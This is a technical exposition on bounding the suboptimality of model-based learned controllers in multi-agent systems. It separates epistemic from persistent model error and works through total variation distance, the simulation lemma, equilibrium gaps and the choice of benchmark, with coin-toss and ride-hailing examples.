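# Separating epistemic from persistent model errors when bounding the suboptimality of a learned controller in a multi-agent system

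## Learned controllers, model error and lost value

A learned controller is a rule for choosing actions, prices or instructions, computed from a model fitted to data. For example, a ride-hailing company might fit a model of city traffic to logs of its drivers' movements, then use the model to work out where to send each driver next. The model is never exactly right, so the dispatch rule usually earns less than a better-informed one would. This shortfall is the controller's suboptimality, measured as the value of a stated comparison policy minus the value the learned controller obtains in the true system.

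A suboptimality bound is a proven upper limit on the shortfall. Analysts usually derive it from the distance between the model and the system, which has two parts that need different remedies. One part comes from having too few observations, and it shrinks as relevant observations accumulate. The other comes from how the modellers built the model or where they got the observations, and collecting more of the same data does not reduce it. For example, the traffic model may have no variable for rain, or the logs may cover only weekdays.

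### A decision process with several agents

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov game, which Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, define by these ingredients:

- a finite set of agents, or players;
- a state $s$, which describes the system at one moment, such as the position of every car;
- a joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$, with one action for each agent;
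- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$, whatever happened earlier;
- a reward $r^i(s, a)$ for each agent $i$ at each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$.

A policy gives, for each state, the action to take or the odds with which to pick it. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s_0$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

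$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Subramanian and colleagues multiply this sum by $1-\gamma$, which reduces it to 1. Many authors do not, so anyone comparing two published bounds has to check which convention each one uses. The values below are discounted sums without the $1-\gamma$ factor.

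A game with one player is a Markov decision process. So is a system in which a central controller chooses every agent's action to maximise one shared reward, since the joint action can be treated as a single action. Often a controller steers only some of the agents, or sets a price that all of them respond to. If the agents it does not control follow fixed policies, their behaviour is part of the transition probabilities the controller faces, but those probabilities change if the agents adapt.

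The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, joint actions, and a complete model needs a transition distribution for each of them in every state. Mean-field models avoid this by assuming a very large population of interchangeable agents and tracking only the share of the population in each state. Pásztor, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Efficient Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a dispatcher who coordinates many drivers around a city.

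### Fitting a model and planning in it

Reinforcement learning studies how to choose actions over time from data about their consequences. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-based approach in which an algorithm first estimates the transition probabilities and rewards, then looks for the best policy as if the estimates were accurate. Researchers call this the plug-in approach, and control theorists call the resulting controller the certainty-equivalent controller. The search for a policy usually uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from later rewards to earlier choices. In the simplest case, the algorithm estimates probabilities by counting. If the logs hold 40 occasions on which the drivers took a certain joint action in a certain state, and congestion followed on 30 of them, the estimated probability of congestion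 is 0.75.

*Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2020) covers competing agents in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The planner instead computes an equilibrium of the estimated game, which is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

The planner can also stop before it finds the best policy for the fitted model. This causes an optimisation error, which more computing time reduces. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this error separately from statistical error and from the error of treating a finite population as infinite. The distinction is useful because a perfect model would not remove the optimisation error.

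The way data are collected matters as much as the amount. Chen and colleagues distinguish between a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action, live interaction in which the learner sees only the consequences of its own choices, and a fixed log recorded under an earlier policy. A fixed log may contain none of the joint actions that the new controller will choose.

### Total variation distance

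To say how wrong a model is, one needs a distance between probability distributions. The common choice is total variation distance. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over finitely many outcomes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

Suppose a road is congested with probability 0.7 and clear with probability 0.3, but the model assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$. Equivalently, the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, which is also 0.1 here. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. Some definitions omit the factor of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which doubles every value.

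Total variation distance suits control problems because it bounds the error in an expected payoff. If a clear road is worth 10 and a congested one nothing, and the true probability of a clear road is 0.3 but the model predicts 0.4, the true expected payoff is 3 and the modelled one is 4. The gap of 1 equals the range of payoffs, 10, times the distance, 0.1. With more outcomes, the gap can be smaller than that product but never larger. Model error turns into lost value through steps of this kind.

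A transition model contains one distribution for each pair of state and joint action, so its distance from the true dynamics is also measured separately for each pair. A model can be very accurate on pairs that are common in the logs and too inaccurate to be useful on others.

### The limit model and the two errors

Separating the errors takes three models. Write $P$ for the transition probabilities of the true system and $\hat P$ ("P-hat") for the fitted model. Between them stands the limit model $\bar P$ ("P-bar"), the one that the fitting procedure would approach with unlimited data of the kind being collected. Epistemic error is the distance between $\hat P$ and $\bar P$. Persistent error is the distance between $\bar P$ and $P$. By the triangle inequality, the total error at any state and joint action satisfies

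$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat P, P) \;\le\; \underbrace{d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat P, \bar P)}_{\text{epistemic}} \;+\; \underbrace{d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\bar P, P)}_{\text{persistent}}.$$

The right-hand side can be larger than the left, because the two errors sometimes point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

The limit model $\bar P$ depends on the model class, the fitting procedure and the data source. Changing any of these may change $\bar P$ and therefore the division between the two errors. $\bar P$ is a device for separating these errors and is not observed directly, so a bound on either one must rest on assumptions or further tests.

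One source of persistent error is misspecification, where no model in the chosen class equals the true system. Persistent error can also remain when the class does contain the true system. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from a log of many episodes, each of which includes a snapshot of only $K$ sampled members of the population. It assumes that the true model is among the candidates, but its guarantee still includes a term for estimating the population's state from $K$ agents. Larger snapshots would remove this term, but adding episodes does not.

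Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, and it is part of neither the epistemic nor the persistent model error. In the model of Pásztor and colleagues, an agent's next state is a fixed function of the current situation plus a random disturbance. Someone who knew both the function and the distribution of the disturbance would have no model error but still could not predict the agent's next state exactly. Noise does indirectly increase the epistemic error for a given sample size, because noisier outcomes take more data to average out.

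### A coin and the weather

A coin lands heads with probability 0.8 in dry weather and 0.4 in wet weather, and each toss is equally likely to fall on a dry or a wet day. The modeller does not record the weather and fits a single fixed probability of heads. Over a very long series of tosses, the share of heads settles at 0.6, so the limit model has a probability of 0.6 every day. The persistent error is 0.2 on both dry days (0.8 against 0.6) and wet days (0.4 against 0.6).

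If the modeller has only 100 tosses, 55 of them heads, the fitted bias is 0.55 and the epistemic error is 0.05, which is about typical for that sample size. The epistemic and persistent errors add up on dry days, when the fitted model is off by 0.25, and partly cancel on wet days, when it is off by 0.15. With 10,000 tosses the epistemic error would typically be near 0.005, but the persistent error would still be 0.2. Even an observer who knows the weather and both biases will predict one dry toss in five wrongly, and this remaining error is aleatoric.

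A controller that calls each toss and earns 1 for a correct call will say "heads" every time, since its fitted bias of 0.55 is more than a half. It earns 0.6 per toss on average. A caller who watched the weather would say "tails" on wet days and earn 0.7. The difference of 0.1 is an error floor, the part of the loss that remains even with unlimited data. The epistemic error adds no loss here, because a fitted bias of 0.6 would lead to the same call.

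The modeller can easily change the limit model in two ways. Recording the weather and fitting separate biases for dry and wet days removes the persistent error, but each bias is then estimated from only part of the data. Keeping a single bias but making all the tosses on dry days moves the limit model to 0.8, so the persistent error is zero on dry days and 0.4 on wet ones.

The example also depends on treating the weather as part of the true system. If the description of the coin leaves out the weather, a bias of 0.6 is correct and the variation between days counts as chance. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point with a die, whose roll is pure chance without further measurements but would be deterministic if every relevant physical quantity were measured. An analyst therefore has to define what the state includes before categorizing any error.

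### Competing uses of "epistemic"

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduced many machine-learning researchers to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is usually described as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible, but this doesn't specify how the uncertainty can be reduced. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) names more data or computation, but points out that an agent built on a language model can also reduce its uncertainty by repeating a query to an unreliable service, whose unreliability would ordinarily count as noise.

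In work on mean-field reinforcement learning, Pásztor and colleagues use "epistemic" narrowly, for uncertainty about the dynamics that comes from a lack of data. They expect this uncertainty to shrink as observations arrive, and their algorithm, M³-UCRL, relies on that.

Statisticians often use "epistemic" more broadly. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* counts everything that is not aleatoric as epistemic, including a wrongly specified model class. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) reports that some authors include misspecification and others leave it out. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, finds definitions that conflict even in simple examples.

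Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2025), in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, define epistemic error in the wide sense as the total variation distance between the learner's predictions and the task it is applied to after training. They bound this error by the sum $\alpha + \mathcal{B} + \mathcal{C} + \mathcal{D}$. The term $\mathcal{B}$ is approximation bias, the distance from the training distribution to the nearest model in the class, and it does not depend on sample size. $\mathcal{C}$ is the distance from the fitted model to that nearest model, $\mathcal{D}$ is the shift between training and test distributions, and $\alpha$ is a margin for variation among the test tasks. The probability that the error exceeds this sum is at most the variability of the test tasks divided by $\alpha^2$.

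Only $\mathcal{C}$ among these terms changes with more training data of the same kind. Sloman and colleagues call the whole sum reducible in the sense that a modeller could choose a richer class or gather data nearer to the target. $\mathcal{C}$ is close to epistemic error as defined above but not identical, because they measure it from the best model in the class, and a fitting procedure need not converge to that model. Maximum likelihood, for example, minimises a different measure of distance.

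A third sense comes from work on self-driving cars. Wang, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving*, split a car's prediction error by comparing the prediction it makes from its own sensors with the one it would make if other cars shared information. They call the difference between the two predictions epistemic error, and the rest generalisation error. In a driving simulator, sharing raised the accuracy of five-step predictions from 75% to 87% and of sixty-step predictions from 58% to 72%. These figures show that sharing helps, but not how much accuracy would have improved with more training on local data. No amount of past footage, however, can reveal whether a vehicle is in the blind spot now. The sample size enters their bound through the generalisation error, so their labels are almost the reverse of those used by Pásztor and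 colleagues.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that the confusion is about more than terminology. His example has two regions and a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. In region A, each label is a fair coin flip, independent of the bit. In region B, the label equals the bit. All the training data come from region A, and the task is to predict a label in region B. Under the standard information-theoretic measure, all of the uncertainty about that label is epistemic, because knowing the bit would eliminate it. Yet even a billion more samples from region A would not reduce this uncertainty, although a single sample from region B would remove it.

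One could reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data. Young accepts this and says it concedes his point that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect. He therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a sample-reducible part, which more of the same data removes, and a mechanism-reducible part, which only data from a different source can remove. The proof is short enough to check by hand, and the conclusion seems right.

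He also shows that the distinction between epistemic and persistent error is not sharp in practice. If a small fraction $\eta$ of the samples comes from region B, the uncertainty eventually vanishes, but the number of samples needed grows like $1/\eta$. If only one record in a million comes from region B, a log of ten thousand records will probably contain none.

Epistemic error here means only the distance from the fitted model to the limit model, which will shrink with more data of the kind being collected. Persistent error is everything between the limit model and the true system, whether it comes from a missing variable, a restricted model class, a population seen only in small samples, messages that never arrive or regions that the data never reach. It can be reduced, but not by collecting more of the same data.

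The separation matters because, as Young points out, a single epistemic number does not show whether to collect more data or different data. An estimate of a fair coin's fixed bias from six tosses is typically off by about 0.2, and six hundred tosses reduce that error to about 0.02. A single bias fitted to a million tosses of the weather coin is also off by 0.2, but a second million will not change that error.

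## Choosing the system boundary and the comparison policy

An analyst has to set the boundary between the controller and the system before deriving a suboptimality bound. The model has to predict the consequences of an agent's actions, and if the controller doesn't choose those actions, the model has to predict them too. The ride-hailing company could own a fleet of driverless cars, pay independent drivers, or run one fleet among several in the city, and it needs a different model in each case.

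### What the controller controls

If the company owns every car, one controller sets every agent's action, and the model must predict how traffic and passengers respond to each joint action. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) defines a bound $\delta$ on how much the other agents can affect one agent's transition probabilities. At $\delta = 0$, the cars do not affect one another's movements, and a separate model for each car is enough. For ten cars with five positions and four actions each, the separate models require 200 transition distributions in total, while a joint model requires $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion. If $\delta$ is positive, separate models omit the interaction between cars, which causes a persistent error that longer logs cannot remove.

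Central control also assumes that the agents carry out a single plan. *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* (2024) gives an example where a team agrees on the model but can still miss the optimum because its agents have not agreed on which policy to follow. Two cars that meet on a narrow street have the same problem. It doesn't matter which one gives way, but the street stays blocked if each waits for the other. A bound built only from model error would leave out this loss, because the model is perfect.

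If the drivers are independent, the company can only influence them. Fiscko, Kar and Sinopoli (2022), in *Clustered Control of Transition-Independent MDPs*, describe a central planner who sends signals to agents, who then choose for themselves. The signals could be prices. The state $x$ lists what every agent is doing, and the planner's action $\alpha$ is the list of signals. The model must therefore predict the agents' responses:

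$$p(x' \mid x, \alpha) = \prod_{n} p(x'_n \mid x, \alpha_n).$$

The product means the agents choose independently once each has seen the current state and its own signal. Drivers who phone each other before deciding would break this assumption. The planner does not need to know what the agents want, and can estimate their responses by counting past ones. However, Fiscko and colleagues also assume the responses stay fixed over time. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) studies a planner whose agents are still learning.

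*Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018) models the agents' preferences instead. Agent $i$ minimises a cost $f_i(x) = \sum_j \theta_{ij}\,\phi_j(x)$ plus an incentive that the planner sets. The planner knows the functions $\phi_j$, which might measure travel time and fuel, and learns the weights $\theta_{ij}$ from the agents' choices. Such a model can predict the response to a payment that nobody has tried, which a table of past responses cannot, but it needs stronger assumptions about how the agents choose and what they care about. If drivers also want to be home for dinner and no $\phi_j$ captures this, the missing preference is a source of persistent error. In the paper's simulations, a planner could reach the desired outcome without knowing how the agents decide, but the theory doesn't cover that case.

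A company that runs one of several fleets controls only one agent, so its model must predict the other fleets' policies as well as the traffic. According to *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020), this requires a belief about how the other agents decide and how smart they are, and a policy that is optimal under a mistaken belief will not be optimal for the system. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) reduces the work by modelling a few neighbours and extrapolating to the whole population, and it bounds the reward that the controlled agent loses as a result. If the neighbours are unrepresentative, observing them for longer will not correct the extrapolation.

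Fiscko and colleagues compare their planner to a single learning agent alongside $N-1$ agents with fixed policies. The same kind of analysis can therefore apply to both a planner and a single controlled agent, as long as the other agents do not adapt.

### Four benchmarks

The comparison policy matters as much as the boundary. There are four common choices:

- the full-information optimum, which sees the whole state and knows the true system;
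- the best policy given what the controller observes;
- the best policy in a stated class, such as those that send every driver the same price;
- the incumbent, meaning whatever makes the decisions now.

The weather coin, which lands heads with probability 0.8 on dry days and 0.4 on wet days, shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the controller cannot see the weather but has a barometer that is right nine times in ten. The controller's designers ignored the barometer and fitted a single heads probability for all days, so the controller always calls heads.

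| Comparison policy | What it calls | Reward per toss | Suboptimality of "always heads" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information optimum | Heads if dry, tails if wet | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Best given the observations | Heads if the barometer reads dry, otherwise tails | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Best fixed call | Always heads | 0.60 | 0 |
| Incumbent | Heads or tails at random | 0.50 | −0.10 |

Following the barometer earns $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.76$ when it reads dry and $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$ when it reads wet, an average of 0.66.

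Using the barometer would recover 0.06 of the 0.10 lost relative to the full-information optimum. The other 0.04 comes from the barometer's errors, and only better information about the weather would recover it. Fitting a single bias loses nothing relative to the best fixed call.

The persistent model error is also zero if the analyst compares the controller only with fixed calls and leaves the weather out of the system's description. A persistent error of zero therefore means little unless the analyst states what the controller is being compared with.

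An incumbent can be a stronger benchmark than some others. For example, a human caller who looks out of the window would earn 0.7, more than any policy that relies on the barometer.

Fiscko and colleagues compare policy classes by dividing the agents into clusters and sending one signal to each cluster. The best value with any clustering is at least the best value with one common signal and at most the best value with a separate signal for each agent. With ten agents and four possible signals, a common signal gives the planner 4 options, two clusters give 16, and separate signals give over a million. A company that sends everyone the same price may have the best policy of that class and still lose a lot compared with individual prices, and more data will not close this gap.

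*A Regret Minimization Approach to Multi-Agent Control* (Ghai, Madhushani and colleagues, 2022) compares its agents with the best joint policy that a central designer could have computed in advance. The agents know the dynamics but face adversarial disturbances, so none of their regret relative to that policy comes from a badly fitted model of the dynamics.

What each agent can observe matters more when agents act separately. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021) learn one central model for a cooperative team whose members each see only part of the state. In three communication tasks, their method needed up to 20 times less data. But even with the central model, each member still sees only part of the state when it acts, so the best policy given those partial views is a more informative benchmark than the full-information optimum.

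Asghari, Ouyang and Nayyar study two agents who control separate systems but share a cost function. If the agents know neither system's dynamics and cannot communicate, no learning policy can guarantee that their average loss per step approaches zero over time.

A benchmark policy can also be optimal for a different system from the one the controller was designed for. Fiscko, Kar and Sinopoli (2024), in *Model-Free Learning and Optimal Policy Design in Multi-Agent MDPs*, seek a policy that does best on average when each agent may drop out with a known probability. If every agent stays, this policy can do worse than the optimum for the full group. The planner accepted that shortfall in exchange for protection against dropout, so it would be wrong to call it a model error.

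### Three parts of a delegation policy's loss

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) break down the loss of a learned controller that decides when an AI agent may work alone on a project and when a human should take over. In their model, each mistake by the agent temporarily raises the rate of further mistakes, and a function called the kernel describes how this effect fades. They approximate the kernel by a sum of $K$ decaying exponentials, so a short list of running totals can replace the full history of mistakes. They then train a neural network in a simulator to serve as the controller.

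Write $V^{\text{full}}$ for the best value with full information under the original kernel, and $V_K^{\text{full}}$ for the best value with full information under the approximate one. $V_K^{\text{obs}}$ is the best value for a controller that acts only on its current observations, and $J_K(\hat\pi)$ is the value of the learned policy $\hat\pi$, both under the approximate kernel. Then

$$V^{\text{full}} - J_K(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{V^{\text{full}} - V_K^{\text{full}}}_{\text{kernel approximation}} + \underbrace{V_K^{\text{full}} - V_K^{\text{obs}}}_{\text{restricted observation}} + \underbrace{V_K^{\text{obs}} - J_K(\hat\pi)}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

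The intermediate values cancel, so the identity is exact.

**Kernel approximation.** This part can be negative, because the optimum may be higher in the simplified model than in the original. Its size is at most $\Delta_K$, the largest change in value from swapping the kernels under any one control process. $\Delta_K$ goes to zero as $K$ grows, but $K$ is a modelling choice, so longer records of mistakes would not reduce this part.

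**Restricted observation.** The controller cannot directly see $R$, the running error in the AI agent's recommendations. Yan and colleagues bound the resulting loss by

$$2L_K \int_0^T \sqrt{B(t)}\,dt,$$

where $B(t)$ is the mean squared error of an estimate of $R$ made from the current observations, $L_K$ measures how sensitive the decision problem is to $R$, and $T$ is the project's length. A better estimator tightens this bound, but the loss itself falls only if the controller sees or remembers more. Increasing $K$ need not help.

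The controller sees the agent's recommendation only while the agent is in charge. The recommendation is a fixed function of time and project quality, plus $R$. In this model, also showing the recommendation during human control should remove the loss, because an optimal policy could work out $R$ by subtraction.

The learning error combines two problems. The network may be too small to represent the best policy, or training may have stopped before finding the best policy the network could represent. If $V_K^{\text{net}}$ is the best value a network of that size can achieve, the learning error is the sum of $V_K^{\text{obs}} - V_K^{\text{net}}$, which a larger network can reduce, and $V_K^{\text{net}} - J_K(\hat\pi)$, which better or longer training can reduce. Yan and colleagues do not separate these terms, so readers cannot tell from their learning error whether to enlarge the network or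 improve the training.

The loss from unfinished optimisation is easier to isolate when the planner can list every state. The clustered planner of Fiscko and colleagues improves one cluster's signals at a time and can get stuck below the optimum. Its gap to the optimum is at most the largest change in value from one full planning step over all the clusters, divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a largest change of 0.2, the planner's value is within 2 of the optimum for its model.

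The delegation identity leaves out two things needed to bound the suboptimality of a deployed controller. First, Yan and colleagues specify the kernel for their control experiments instead of estimating it from data. Anyone who fits it to real records must add the epistemic error of that fit, and a persistent error if real mistakes follow a different process. Second, the left-hand side values the learned policy under the approximate kernel. The policy's suboptimality under the original kernel has a further term, $J_K(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$. $\Delta_K$ does not automatically cover this term, because it compares the two models under the same decisions, while a policy that reacts to mistakes will decide differently when the mistakes differ.

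In the simulator, the learned policy scored −93.61 when the AI agent started in charge. The full-information benchmark scored −93.26, and leaving the agent in charge throughout scored −98.13. The learned policy's suboptimality was therefore about 0.35 against the benchmark and −4.52 against permanent AI control, where a negative value means the learned policy scored higher. When the human started in charge, its suboptimality was about 0.45 against the benchmark and −1.35 against permanent human control. All the policies ran in the same simulator, so these gaps include no loss from approximating the kernel. The full-information benchmark is a numerical approximation, so the true optimum may be higher.

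### The equilibrium gap

These benchmarks need a single reward to maximise. Self-interested agents each have their own, and a joint policy with a high total is of little use if one of them would rather do something else. The usual target is therefore the equilibrium gap, the most that any agent could gain by changing only its own policy. For a joint policy $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{i,\,s}\left[\max_{\tilde\pi^i} V^i_{(\tilde\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i})}(s) - V^i_{\pi}(s)\right],$$

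where $V^i$ is agent $i$'s value, $\tilde\pi^i$ is any alternative policy for that agent, and $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the other agents' unchanged policies. A gap of zero is a Nash equilibrium. A gap of at most $\varepsilon$ is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

Suppose two drivers can serve a large airport party only if both go, in which case each earns 4. A driver who goes alone earns nothing, and a driver who stays in town earns 3. Both going, for a total of 8, and both staying, for a total of 6, are equilibria because neither driver gains by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium gap is zero in both cases, even though both drivers earn less when they stay.

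Now suppose a driver who has the town to himself earns 5. Sending both drivers to the airport still gives the highest total, but each could gain 1 by staying in town while the other goes, so the gap is 1. If neither driver randomizes, the only equilibrium is for both to stay in town. A planner who cares about total value needs to report it as well as the gap.

Subramanian and colleagues point out that different equilibria of a general-sum game, one in which the players' interests are neither identical nor directly opposed, can have different values. A small model error could therefore lead a planner to a different equilibrium and greatly change the total. The gap is less sensitive to model error. If the model misstates no agent's value by more than $e$ under any joint policy, an exact equilibrium of the model has a gap of at most $2e$ in the true game, because the model may overstate an agent's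 current value by $e$ and understate by another $e$ the value it could get by deviating. Subramanian and colleagues prove a result of this kind for Markov games and use it to derive the number of samples needed.

An analyst should also check which deviations a claimed equilibrium rules out. The theory of Ratliff and Fiez uses local Nash equilibria, where no agent can gain by slightly changing its own action. An agent might still gain from a large change, and the equilibrium gap would then be positive.

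*Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (2024) combines equilibrium with total value by defining efficiency as the value that agents can reach in approximate equilibrium, as a fraction of the best value that full coordination could achieve. A mediator, such as a government, controls a share $\theta$ of the economy. At $\theta = 1$ the game becomes an ordinary control problem and efficiency is 100%, but more central control may lower the best achievable value. If that value is 100 with little control and 80 with full control, an economy under little control produces 90 at 90% efficiency, while one under full control produces 80 at 100% efficiency. The paper therefore proposes maximising efficiency multiplied by the best achievable value.

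## Translating model error into lost value

Suboptimality is measured in rewards, so an analyst has to convert the distance between a fitted model and the true system, which is measured in probabilities, into lost reward. The first step is to bound the error in a fixed policy's value when it is computed from the model. The second is to bound how much a planner loses by relying on these inaccurate values.

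### The simulation lemma

The standard result for a fixed policy is the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to early work on efficient exploration. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that the planner knows the rewards, and that the fitted transition probabilities are within $e$ of the true ones, in total variation distance, at every state and joint action. Then for every policy $\pi$ and state $s$,

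$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V^\pi$ is the policy's value in the true system and $\hat V^\pi$ is its value in the model.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Write $r^\pi(s)$ for the expected reward in state $s$ under $\pi$, and $P^\pi(s' \mid s)$ for the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$. Then

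$$V^\pi(s) = r^\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^\pi(s' \mid s)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad \hat V^\pi(s) = r^\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P^\pi(s' \mid s)\, \hat V^\pi(s').$$

Subtracting these equations cancels the immediate rewards. Adding and subtracting $\gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P^\pi(s' \mid s) V^\pi(s')$ then gives

$$V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s) = \underbrace{\gamma \sum_{s'} \left(P^\pi - \hat P^\pi\right)(s' \mid s)\, V^\pi(s')}_{\text{one wrong step}} + \underbrace{\gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P^\pi(s' \mid s)\left(V^\pi(s') - \hat V^\pi(s')\right)}_{\text{errors in later values}}.$$

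True values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The error in an expected payoff is at most the range of payoffs times the total variation distance, so one wrong step contributes at most $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. The errors in later values are averaged and then discounted, so they contribute at most $\gamma \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest value error in any state. Therefore

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

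The multiplier $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is the horizon factor. It contains $1/(1-\gamma)$ twice because an error at one step can change the remaining value by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the model can be wrong again at every later step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is 90, so a model error of at most 0.01 produces an error of at most 0.9 in a policy's value, when the largest possible value is 10. Multiplying values by $1-\gamma$ reduces the factor to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 9, but also reduces the largest possible value to 1, so the relative error is the same.

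Lobel and Parr measure transition error by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, so their formula has an extra factor of $\tfrac12$. They also allow reward errors of up to $\epsilon_R$, which adds $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ to the bound. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward error of 0.01 adds 0.1.

With several agents, $e$ must bound the error in the joint transition distribution. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers models that predict each state variable separately, and its bound sums the variables' errors before applying the horizon factor. Suppose a company models ten cars separately, each to within 0.005, and the cars move independently given the state and joint action. The joint error can then be close to 0.05, and the simulation lemma allows a value error of up to 4.5.

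### The loss from planning in the wrong model

Let $\pi^\star$ be the best policy in the true system and $\hat\pi$ the best policy in the fitted model. The controller's suboptimality is

$$V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\hat\pi} = \underbrace{\left(V^{\pi^\star} - \hat V^{\pi^\star}\right)}_{\text{model undervalues } \pi^\star} + \underbrace{\left(\hat V^{\pi^\star} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}\right)}_{\text{at most zero}} + \underbrace{\left(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\right)}_{\text{model overvalues } \hat\pi}.$$

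The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. The simulation lemma bounds each of the others, so

$$V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor of two appears because the model can be wrong about both policies, in opposite directions. Suppose sending a car to the airport is worth 7 but the model predicts 6.1, and sending it to the station is worth 5.4 but the model predicts 6.2. Neither prediction is off by more than 0.9, but the planner chooses the station and loses 1.6. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, uses a theorem of this kind to explain why certainty equivalence works so well in sequential decision problems.

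The comparison policy can be any policy that the planner could have chosen, not only the true optimum. If the planner stops at a policy within $\eta$ of the model's best, the bound grows by $\eta$. If the comparison policy uses information that the controller cannot see, the middle bracket can be positive, and the analyst must add the loss from restricted observation separately.

For self-interested agents, we can substitute the value error from the simulation lemma into the earlier bound on the equilibrium gap. An exact equilibrium of the model therefore has a gap of at most $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the true game.

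*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang et al., 2026) proves a similar bound for planners that simulate whole action sequences and execute the one with the lowest predicted cost. The chosen plan's true cost is at most $2g$ higher than the best plan's, where $g$ is the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the candidate plans. A planner can choose a worse plan because the model underestimates that plan's cost or because it overestimates the best plan's cost. For example, if the best plan costs 1 but the model predicts 5, the planner will prefer a plan whose true and predicted costs are both 3. The paper concludes that only underestimates do harm, but its own inequality also includes any overestimate of the best plan's cost.

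All of these bounds depend on the model's errors at the states and joint actions that the comparison policy or the controller visits. A low average prediction error is not enough, because a planner may choose actions that are rare or absent in the training data. In an experiment by You and colleagues, the success rates of models trained from different random seeds varied by fourteen percentage points, but their one-step validation error was essentially uncorrelated with success.

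### Splitting the error

The limit model $\bar P$ now divides this bound in two. Let $e_{\text{ep}}$ be the largest epistemic error at any state and joint action, and $e_{\text{per}}$ the largest persistent error. The triangle inequality gives $e \le e_{\text{ep}} + e_{\text{per}}$, so

$$V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, e_{\text{ep}}}_{\text{shrinks with data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, e_{\text{per}}}_{\text{error floor}}.$$

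The same horizon factor multiplies both parts, so a persistent error that looks negligible in a one-step test can produce a large floor. The table shows the floor for a persistent error of 0.001.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Largest possible value | Horizon factor | Error floor | Floor as a share of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 0.18 | 1.8% |
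| 0.99 | 100 | 9,900 | 19.8 | 19.8% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,998 | 199.8% |

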